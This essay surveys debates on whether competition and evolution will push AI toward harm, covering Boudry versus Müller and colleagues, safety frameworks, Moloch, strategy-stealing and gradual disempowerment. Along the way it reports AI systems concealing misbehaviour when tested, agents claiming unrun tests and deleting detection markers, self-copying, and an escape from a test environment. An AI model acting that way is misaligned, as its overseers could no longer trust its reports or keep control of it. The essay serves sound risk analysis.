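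A clever system might also work out what people are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that the system would have to be selfish already to want to do this, which makes the objection circular. But selection can favour concealment even if it did not create the selfishness. Suppose accidents in training leave 100 of 1,000 candidate models misbehaving openly and another ten misbehaving only when they detect no test. The developer's tests catch 90 of the first group and one of the second. Bad models fall from 11% of the candidates to 2% of those that pass, but the share of bad models that hide their misbehaviour rises from 9% to 47%. The developer will then build its next models from the ones that passed.

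### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, an AI researcher and two evolutionary biologists, published a more cautious version of the evolutionary argument, *Evolvable AI*, in *PNAS*. They distinguish breeder conditions, in which people decide what counts as success and control copying, from ecosystem conditions, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and success is whatever keeps them spreading. They argue that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

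Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Short parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying code, and their hosts then evolved resistance.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, is closer to current AI. It keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards ecosystem conditions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people chose the tests and no agent copies itself in the wild. Quillette published a version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

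Boudry is right that this selection is breeding, but breeders do not always get the traits they want. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run. When the researchers rewarded agents for not making such false claims, one agent scored well by removing the markers they used to detect them.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring, because a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which a system would need to escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This is good evidence that ability alone does not create a wish to escape. It is weaker evidence about control, because a chess program can only move pieces, while an AI agent may be able to run code, send emails and spend money.

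A system may not need much intelligence to do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what happens when AI has many breeders. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. Müller and colleagues point out that even if the developer selected for docility, a social media platform may then favour versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may favour versions that evade filters. Boudry replies that these are still human breeders with human purposes, like the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops. He thinks their varied aims make it less likely that all AI will become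 selfish.

His reply shows that such selection isn't blind, but it can still be harmful. He accepts the comparison with tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. Having a variety of breeders won't protect anyone either if most of them are under pressure to win the same thing, such as market share.

### The exchange in July 2026

In July, *PNAS* published Boudry's short commentary on the paper, along with the authors' reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but called their view of how near it is "overstated".

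Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that these systems did not evolve the ability. But once systems can copy themselves, people may lose control of which ones spread.

They also argue that breeding can fail, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a developer that tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want governments to plan for the worst case without waiting for certainty.

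Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders have always judged animals by appearance and behaviour, without understanding their genes. He also objects that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led people to burn more fossil fuel, which killed many people. He allows that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe might justify special caution.

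One of his readers objected that the danger had already arrived, because agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an escape is serious, but it would count as evolution only if the agents also made lasting copies of themselves that differed from one another and passed on their differences.

If AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but this offers limited reassurance because parasites that did so would usually have died out too, leaving them out of the count. Feral AI also might not need people the way parasites need their hosts. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

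Both sides would still ban the release of self-copying agents. They disagree about how urgent the danger is and how much regulation AI needs while people still control its copying.

### Measuring how evolvable a system is

To enforce such a ban, a regulator would need to know which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties. Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine show how the check might work.

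| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | Yes, each program copies itself | Yes, the software creates new agents |
| Passes on what it has acquired | Yes, in its code | Yes, in its code |
| Produces variation | Yes, through random errors | Yes, a language model rewrites the code |
| Faces selection | Yes, for memory and processing time | Yes, on tests that people chose |
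| Can act on the outside world | No | Very little, since it runs in a sandbox |

The answers are almost the same for both systems, even though one is an ecosystem and the other is a breeding programme. So regulators would also have to ask who sets the standard for success and who can stop the copying.

Rana and Singh would also make developers of powerful agents record each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memory and any models merged into it. Before releasing an agent, the developer would have to show that the agent can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and that it shuts down reliably when told to. People would have to be able to revoke every version, which a company can do if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights, because it can't recall the copies.

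### Whether anything is trying to survive

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that AI development selects for survival. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) points out that evolution built every animal around self-preservation because an animal has to stay alive to reproduce. Training an AI model, by contrast, adjusts its parameters to reduce errors on a task, and researchers keep the designs and training methods that give useful results. Neither process rewards a system for continuing to exist.

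It can even be hard to identify which entity would survive in a competition among AI systems, since one product may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, and thousands of copies of a model may share the same updates. Drexler accepts that language models can act as if they wanted to survive, since they learn from text by people who do, but he regards this as a habit that developers can change. He worries more about systems that give people what they appear to want while damaging their judgement, as social media feeds can.

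This is a strong argument against expecting a survival instinct by default, but a weaker one against Hendrycks, because a harmful trait can spread even among systems that have no such instinct. If developers keep reusing a training method that makes models deceptive, deception will become more common, even though each model lasts only a few months. Boudry goes further than Drexler and claims that a deployed model's future never depends on how well it deceives anyone. This is doubtful when developers train language models on an audience's approval, because a successful deception can then shape the next version.

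### Who controls copying, and what buyers reward

Much of the disagreement is about whether people will keep control of how AI systems are copied, and what buyers will choose when they are under pressure themselves. Even Boudry expects selfish systems to evolve if AI systems copy themselves freely. If people stay in control, the result depends on whether they reward docility or performance.

Buyers often want both docility and performance. A programmer does not want a coding agent that deletes her files, however fast it works. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are competing to improve alignment, meaning AI that does what people intend, because newer models score better on alignment tests. But those scores measure alignment only indirectly, and a model could improve them by recognising when someone is testing it. Buyers also have less reason to demand docility when the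 harm falls on someone else. The programmer would notice her missing files, but she might never hear about a stranger whose data her agent had exposed.

### When rivals are close behind

Developers are under pressure too, and it is likely to be greater when their rivals are close behind. A developer that is three months ahead can spend three months on extra safety work and still finish first, even if its rival does none, but with a one-week lead it can spend only a week. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins, and each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the risk of disaster can rise when more teams join the race or when the teams are more hostile to one another. It also rises when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that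 knows it is behind has a reason to gamble.

Real developers compete repeatedly rather than for a single prize. They release new models every few months, and a developer that falls behind can catch up later. But some of its customers may have left by then, so it still has a reason to avoid delays.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. By April 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all made some allowance for rivals that took fewer precautions.

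| Framework | How rivals affect it | Conditions or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones | It would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it follows its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | It argues that the measures protect society only if all relevant developers take them |
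| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause alone, and lists separately what it thinks the entire industry should do | It would delay development if it had a significant lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant |

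OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. Anthropic made a larger change in 2026, when it dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

In its 2024 clause, Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. This is plausible for some dangers. If one chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, a second that does so may not help criminals much more. But the reasoning fails for harms that add up, as on the lake, where the thousandth farm to switch off its filter does the same $1,000 of damage as the first.

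OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, which limits how far its safeguards can fall in one step. But if every developer promises only to be a little safer than the least safe one, that developer's safeguards determine the standard for all of them.

Conditional promises can also help developers cooperate. A company that keeps its safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs is playing something like tit-for-tat, which gives its rivals a reason to be careful. This works only if companies can see one another's precautions and restore their own when a rival's improve. An unconditional promise to be careful gives rivals no such incentive, though it protects the public more for as long as it lasts.

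### Competition as a cause and as an excuse

When a developer weakens a safeguard and blames its rivals, competition may have forced the change, or the developer may have wanted to make it anyway. A developer would be likely to give Kaplan's explanation in either case, because blaming competitors sounds better than admitting to wanting the revenue.

A better test is whether a company's precautions change with the size of its lead. If competition is the cause, companies should relax their precautions as rivals catch up and strengthen them as they pull ahead. If it is mostly an excuse, they will cite rivals however large their lead is. Three companies and a handful of revisions are too few to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI's case would at least be easier to judge, because its conditions require it to announce the change, and outsiders could compare the date with that of the rival's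 release.

Competition can also be a cause of a company's decision even when the company could have resisted it. A developer might survive a three-month delay with fewer customers and lower profits, much as a fish farmer could keep her filter running while fewer than 700 others polluted. If the developer refuses to delay, competition explains why a delay would have reduced its sales and profits, but its leaders still chose not to accept those losses.

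A developer that holds back is at less of a disadvantage if its closest rival does the same. Suppose two leading companies discover that their models can break a code that protects people's data. If both restrict access to the findings, neither falls behind the other, but if they also pause the research, both may fall behind developers that continue it.

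## Whether the slide toward harm is inevitable

If two AI developers both restrict a dangerous discovery, they protect each other only while both keep to the restriction and nobody else catches up. Some writers expect every arrangement of this kind to break down eventually, however sensible the people involved. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) is the best-known statement of that view.

One of his examples is a group of rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their plentiful spare time making art. As they multiply, food runs short, and in the end the only rats left are those that do nothing but compete and consume. *Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's commentary on the essay, adds the example of a local school system that moved the start of its school year from late August to early August, which gave pupils more time to prepare for the year-end tests. The blogger expects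 all schools to follow, after which none will have an advantage and families will have lost their August holidays.

### From one lost value to all of them

The general argument has five steps:

1. Competitors care about things that don't help them win, such as art, leisure or honesty.
2. One of them finds a way to give up one of these things for a competitive advantage.
3. That competitor prospers. The others make the same sacrifice or lose to those who have.
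4. Once everyone has made it, nobody is ahead any more, but what they gave up is gone.
5. The process repeats until there is nothing left to give up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people who live as software and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, because the programs are more efficient, until no conscious person remains. In his other scenario, play, humour and art disappear. He suggested that people evolved some of these habits to display qualities that are hard to fake, so competitors who found a more efficient way to prove their abilities might drop these habits. Dafoe's argument about useful weapons has the same form but concerns whole societies.

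Alexander asks why the world isn't already much worse, and *Notes From Moloch* quotes his four answers. Spare resources let competitors keep some luxuries for a while. Physical limits make some cruelty inefficient, since badly treated workers produce less. Competitors often have to supply things that people want. And people can coordinate. He expects the first three to weaken as technology improves, leaving coordination as the only lasting protection. Coffee growers, for example, have to please coffee drinkers, but only until someone discovers a pesticide that raises yields and makes the drinkers ill without their knowing why.

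### What has to be true for every value to go

The argument depends on several premises that its supporters rarely state.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Time is unlimited | The competition ends, or its rules change, before the value has gone |
| Selection is strong | Luck, copying errors or slow turnover outweigh the advantage |
| New variants keep appearing | Nobody finds a way to compete without the value |
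| Nobody coordinates effectively | Competitors agree on a rule and enforce it |

A small disadvantage can reduce a group to a tiny share of the total if it lasts long enough. Suppose one group of investors reinvests everything and increases its capital by 10% a year. A second group earns the same return but spends 1% of its capital each year on art, so its capital grows by 8.9%. If the second group starts with 99% of the money, it will hold less than half after 458 years and less than half a per cent after 1,000 years.

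Even with unlimited time, competition eliminates a value only if the yearly loss from keeping it does not shrink fast enough. If the cost of art halved every year, from 1% to 0.5% and so on, the art lovers would lose only about 2% of their relative wealth in total, however long the competition continued. Their share would settle just below 99%.

A falling share is also not always a loss. The art lovers' capital still grows by 8.9% a year, so they spend more on art every year even as they become a smaller part of the economy. They lose what they care about only if both groups need something limited, such as land, or if the richer group uses its wealth to take what the other has. Food is limited on the rats' island, so the artists there starve.

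New variants can restore a value as well as remove it. If 1% of the pure investors took up art each year because people enjoy it, their share would never grow. Every human generation is born with much the same tastes, which may be one reason art has survived hard centuries. Bostrom's software people would lack this protection if they could edit their tastes and copy the result exactly.

### Competition that everyone would like to end

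In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. One is negative-sum competition, which all the participants have a reason to end. Two countries in an arms race would both rather keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. On the lake, even Steve has a reason to vote for a rule that keeps every filter running, if he can't get an exemption.

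Coordination would solve the problem, and it doesn't conflict with anyone's goals. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make promises easier to keep and check. A farmer may still refuse to cooperate, as Mike did, but a negotiator can at least offer every farmer a better outcome than the ruined lake.

The other problem is that some competitors' values may put them at a disadvantage. The main idea on this question is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019. It holds, roughly, that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use.

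The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then win by using that strategy, since an extra mark on the board is never a disadvantage. Christiano applied the idea to a world in which people control 99% of the resources and AI systems with alien goals control the other 1%. If people can copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

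For example, suppose a humane civilisation competes with an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Both will build factories, save resources, make alliances and defend themselves. They need to differ only at the end, when one spends its resources on good lives and the other on paperclips.

### Rivals that want the harm itself

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a value system he compares to locusts. Its adherents want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy would help them reach the next one slightly faster, they would burn it. A paperclip maker spreading through space wouldn't, because it needs the matter for paperclips. A humane civilisation could copy the locusts only by destroying the resources it had set out to use.

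The humane civilisation and the paperclip maker could agree not to burn galaxies, because both lose by it. The locusts have no such reason to agree. This is why Carlsmith regards failures of the strategy-stealing assumption as the harder problem. He lists other ways in which good values could be a handicap:

| What a good competitor may do | What a rival gains by not doing it |
|---|---|
| Refuse to lie or steal | It can use any method that works |
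| Avoid methods that cause suffering | It can choose the most effective method regardless |
| Protect human bodies, which need food and clean air | It has nothing so fragile to defend |
| Make sure its successors share its values | It can expand and redesign itself with fewer checks |
| Hold values that are hard to sell to others | It attracts supporters more easily |
| Stop to consider whether its goals are right | It moves first |

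Agreement could still help with some of these. A competitor that is willing to lie may accept a rule against lying if it loses more from its rivals' lies than it gains from its own. Even locusts might accept a treaty if war would slow their growth more than the treaty would. Agreement is impossible only if a competitor wants the destructive act for its own sake, or would win so easily that nobody can offer it anything.

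Carlsmith also admits that he can choose whichever rival would cause the most trouble. Most value systems would probably be at a disadvantage against some conceivable rival, but that rival also has to come into existence. He thinks competition could gradually produce one. For example, a founder who starts to enjoy her company's growth for its own sake will reinvest money that another founder would spend on family, so her company may grow faster.

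### The price of good values in a race to expand

A competitor may lose little by keeping good values if it can postpone acting on them. Carl Shulman, who helped model the race to build powerful AI, argued this in *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* (2012). A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy beings can send out the same probes as a rival that wants only to spread, then create the happy beings after settling each place. Until then, it has to preserve a record of its goals, which takes up very little space.

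The investors who spent 1% of their capital on art fell behind because every dollar they spent would otherwise have grown. Expansion through space may be different. If launching the next probes takes 1% of a star's energy, and more energy would not make them any faster, a civilisation can use the other 99% for happiness without falling behind. Shulman's argument fails to the extent that burning more energy does make probes faster. If it made them 1% faster, the locusts would be about ten light-years ahead after travelling a thousand.

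Being ahead matters less if latecomers can't take what others have already settled. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space warfare favours defenders at about 80%, because attackers must send their weapons so far. The reader therefore estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. But the most efficient structures in space might be too large to move, which would make them easy to hit. These figures are guesses about technology that nobody has built. Still, the dispute depends partly on physics, so reasoning about values alone can't settle it.

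### What it costs to restrict competition

If some rivals can't be bargained with, the remaining option is to prevent them from arising or growing. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that reliably controlling evolution would require a "singleton", meaning a single decision-making body at the highest level, such as a world government. It would have to be strong enough to stop any group from opting out, though it would not have to be a dictatorship.

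Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some restriction of this kind, and he finds the prospect frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. A body that can suppress dangerous competitors can also suppress harmless ones, as guilds and monopolies have often done. It could become a tyranny, or just be incompetent, with no rival to replace it.

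Coordination can also keep a harmful arrangement in place. Alexander imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate the system, but none dares to stop first. He uses this example to introduce competitive traps, but nobody in the country gains an advantage by taking the shocks. The citizens suffer because they enforce a bad rule so effectively, and a singleton would bring the same danger.

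Whether the danger is worth accepting also depends on how bad unrestricted competition would be. Bostrom's empty future depends on competitors being able to do without consciousness. Carlsmith thinks this is an open question, because any mind clever enough to build spaceships and model itself might be conscious. If so, a world of locusts could contain a great deal of experience and invention, as well as war. He compares it to nature, which people already disagree about how to value, but still thinks it could be bad enough to justify precautions.

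### Losing control without a culprit

Most of these scenarios involve a rival with bad values. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people might lose control without one. In his story of a "production web", companies automate their management one after another because automated firms work faster. These firms increasingly trade with one another, and people can no longer follow what the firms are doing. Nobody wants to harm humanity, but production gradually uses up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever firms or people take part, since a company that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that does.

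*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops the idea for economies, governments and culture. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a general strike could ruin it. If it got the same revenue from data centres and its army consisted of machines, it could neglect its citizens and still fund and defend itself, even if the constitution had not changed.

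Each change can make the next one easier. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend the savings on lobbying against rules that would slow automation. Culture could change too if AI systems write most of what people read. Markets respond to people who have money, so they would respond less to human wishes if most of the money belonged to someone or something else. Carlsmith made this point in reply to a listener who suggested that markets reward goodness because they give people what they want.

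The main reply is that AI systems that serve their users would help them avoid this. Christiano argued, in response to Critch, that the production web depends on AI systems that fail to act for the people they work for. A shareholder could ask her AI adviser whether the company's plans would leave her grandchildren without water. An honest and capable adviser would tell her, and she and the other shareholders could vote for something else. People also don't have to work to have influence. Pensioners who own shares can hire others to act for them, much as parents can hire a guard to protect their children. In Carlsmith's terms, the guard's labour serves the parents' values.

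This is a good answer to the claim that people would drift into disaster without noticing. It is less convincing once they have noticed, because if a shareholder votes to slow her company down, it may lose its market to another company. She then needs an agreement with other companies' shareholders, and governments to enforce it. The reply also depends on governments continuing to protect property and votes after they have stopped depending on the people who hold them. Some states with large oil revenues already rely little on taxing their citizens, and many of them give their citizens little say. Norway has both oil wealth and democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the institutions people have in place when the change comes matter.

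### How much slack there is

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's argument describes a world unlike the real one. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, he goes through the essay's examples and finds that most of the traps occur much less often than the argument implies. Local governments pass many rules that businesses dislike. The United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armies, which would be surprising if every country had to arm to its limit. Scientists have exposed one another's weak methods and improved their standards.

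He blames the pessimism on treating ordinary rivalry as perfect competition, which in economics means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry, full information and no transport costs. Under those conditions, price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and a firm that spends money on anything unnecessary fails. Real firms have slack because they have loyal customers and distant rivals, much as governments gained slack from safer borders.

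Slack, however, protects a strategy from only some kinds of selection. Until most of the lake's farms are polluting, a farm with a filter is in no danger of closing. But its owner can see that polluters earn more, and she may copy them, or one of them may use his extra profit to buy her farm. Slack preserves the filter only if she is content to earn less than her neighbours and none of them takes over her farm.

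Mowshowitz also suggests that people often give up slack mainly so that others will notice, even when the sacrifice is inefficient. He says he has not yet justified this claim. For example, an employee might stay late every evening to look committed without getting more done. If that is common, a company that sent its staff home could do better than its rivals, and competition would restore some of the slack people had given up.

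Alexander could answer that the present is a brief period of plenty, and that rats who had just reached a new island would also think the warnings exaggerated. Mowshowitz points out that people had much that they valued even when most of them lived close to starvation. This is better evidence than modern prosperity because competition was harsher then. But that competition was among humans, who are roughly equal in ability. Mowshowitz concedes that his reply would not work against artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any mental task) or any other very powerful optimiser.

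### Values that competition created

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge went further and argued that competition produced the values that Alexander expects it to destroy. Friendship helps animals survive hard times, because friends share food and protection. Anger at cheats discourages cheating. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat individuals who fight alone, so kindness and fairness spread.

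He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Plankton compete fiercely for light and food in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others benefit from specialising in attacking it. An organism also has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be the best at everything.

But variety is not necessarily good. *Notes From Moloch* quotes Alexander's example of a wasp that paralyses a caterpillar and lays its eggs inside, so that its young can eat the caterpillar alive. Evolution produced both the wasp and human friendship. Millidge accepts that cooperation evolves only under certain conditions, and that advanced AI could change each of them.

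| Condition | Why it supports cooperation | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can unite against a bully | One system might become stronger than all the rest together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides lose if they stop dealing with each other | Systems with a single fixed goal may have little to trade |
| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memories could make reputations last longer |
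| Good communication | Partners can make plans and settle disputes | Systems could share their internal states directly |
| Limited ability to calculate | Rules such as "do not steal" save effort | A system might work out exactly when stealing pays |

Some of these changes would help. AI systems that could read one another's internal states might find it almost impossible to deceive each other. Millidge also distinguishes a competitor that is stronger than any other from one that is stronger than all the others combined. A coalition could still threaten the first, so power need not be exactly equal.

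The main objection is that these conditions favour cooperation only among equals. Carlsmith remarks that people are often unkind to the weak, even though they benefit from cooperating with one another. The meat industry is an extreme example, in which huge numbers of people cooperate but the animals cannot reward good treatment or punish bad treatment. AI systems could be honest and loyal to one another while treating people as people treat farm animals, which is close to what Hendrycks expects.

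Millidge says he has no good answer to what people should do in such a world. He suggests making as many AI systems as possible care about human beings, so that a coalition of them would have the motive and the power to stop a dangerous one. He also hopes brain implants might let people take part in AI society more nearly as equals. Both proposals would need deliberate effort, whereas the kindness he describes among people and animals evolved without anyone planning it.

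### When selection is too weak

Alexander treats slack as protection, but Millidge thinks it mostly leads to decay. Most random changes to something that works well make it worse, and without competition nothing removes the harmful ones. The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar worry about whole cultures in a series of essays on what he calls cultural drift.

Hanson argues that a few centuries ago the world had many thousands of small peasant cultures, most of them poor. If one of them adopted a damaging custom, famine, disease or war soon weakened it, and its neighbours took its place. Today a few large, rich and closely connected cultures contain most of humanity. They rarely die out, so selection among them is weak, but their norms change faster than ever. Hanson therefore expects harmful habits to accumulate, as copying errors would in a species that had stopped competing.

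Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. If women have 1.4 each, every generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. He thinks that small, insular groups with large families may eventually take over. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers have been doubling roughly every 20 years. If that continued for two centuries, there would be more than 400 million. Conditions will almost certainly change before then, but the figures show that even weak selection can have large effects if it continues long enough.

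A custom that spreads poorly is not necessarily harmful. Many parents prefer a small family, and a shrinking culture has low fitness but may be a good place to live. Hanson's case for harm is stronger where he points to losses that don't depend on whose customs survive, such as too few workers to support the old. Even then, he would have to show that small families became common because selection was weak. People may instead have fewer children because of the cost of housing or better job opportunities for women.

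Hanson and Alexander can both be right, because selection can be strong among companies and weak among cultures. But they can't both use changing cultural values as an example, because if whole cultures hardly compete, competition between them does not explain the change.

### Can happen, tends to happen, must happen

The disagreement is partly about which premises will continue to hold.

| Position | What it needs to be true | What would count against it |
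|---|---|---|
| Alexander and Bostrom: competition removes every value that competitors can trade away | Lasting costs, strong selection, new variants and no effective coordination, all at once and for long enough | A rule that lasts, or values that cost almost nothing to keep |
| Carlsmith: good values may be a handicap | A rival whose values give it a lasting advantage, and nobody stops it in time | Shulman's argument, or strong defences |
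| Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues: institutions drift away from people | Institutions stop needing people, and people fail to correct them | People who keep real ownership and votes |
| Mowshowitz: competition is rarely that harsh | Slack continues, and people choose to use it | Much more capable competitors |
| Millidge: competition favours cooperation | Rough equality and repeated dealings | One party that no coalition can resist |
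| Hanson: weak selection does harm | Bad habits that stronger selection would have removed | Habits with other causes, or that harm nobody |

Competition can destroy things that all the competitors value. The lake example shows that this is possible in theory, and nobody in this debate denies it. Carlsmith's distinction matters even for this modest claim, because it separates losses that everyone has a reason to prevent from losses that some competitor wants.

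Whether competition tends to lead to harm depends on the setting. Harm is more likely where giving up a value brings a lasting advantage, where rivals can see and copy the sacrifice, and where nobody can enforce a rule against it. Mowshowitz's examples are evidence against a strong tendency in ordinary life, but they are much weaker evidence about AI, which may remove the limits on time, copying and ability that have protected people so far. Anyone who claims a general tendency also has to count the competitions that made people more cooperative, and Alexander's essay mostly lists competitions that led to harm.

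The claim that harm must happen is much stronger, and neither Alexander nor Bostrom establishes it. The conclusion would follow if every premise held forever, but Bostrom thought that a singleton could prevent the harm. Even endless competition doesn't have to produce the same result everywhere. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France, and both conventions last because each works best where it is already common. A cooperative convention could last in the same way if newcomers who ignored it did badly.

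Optimists can't be certain either. If coordination had a 1% chance of failing irreversibly in each century, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries. But if that risk halved every century, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 2%. Both sides therefore need to justify their assumptions about whether the risk would keep falling as people learned to manage it.
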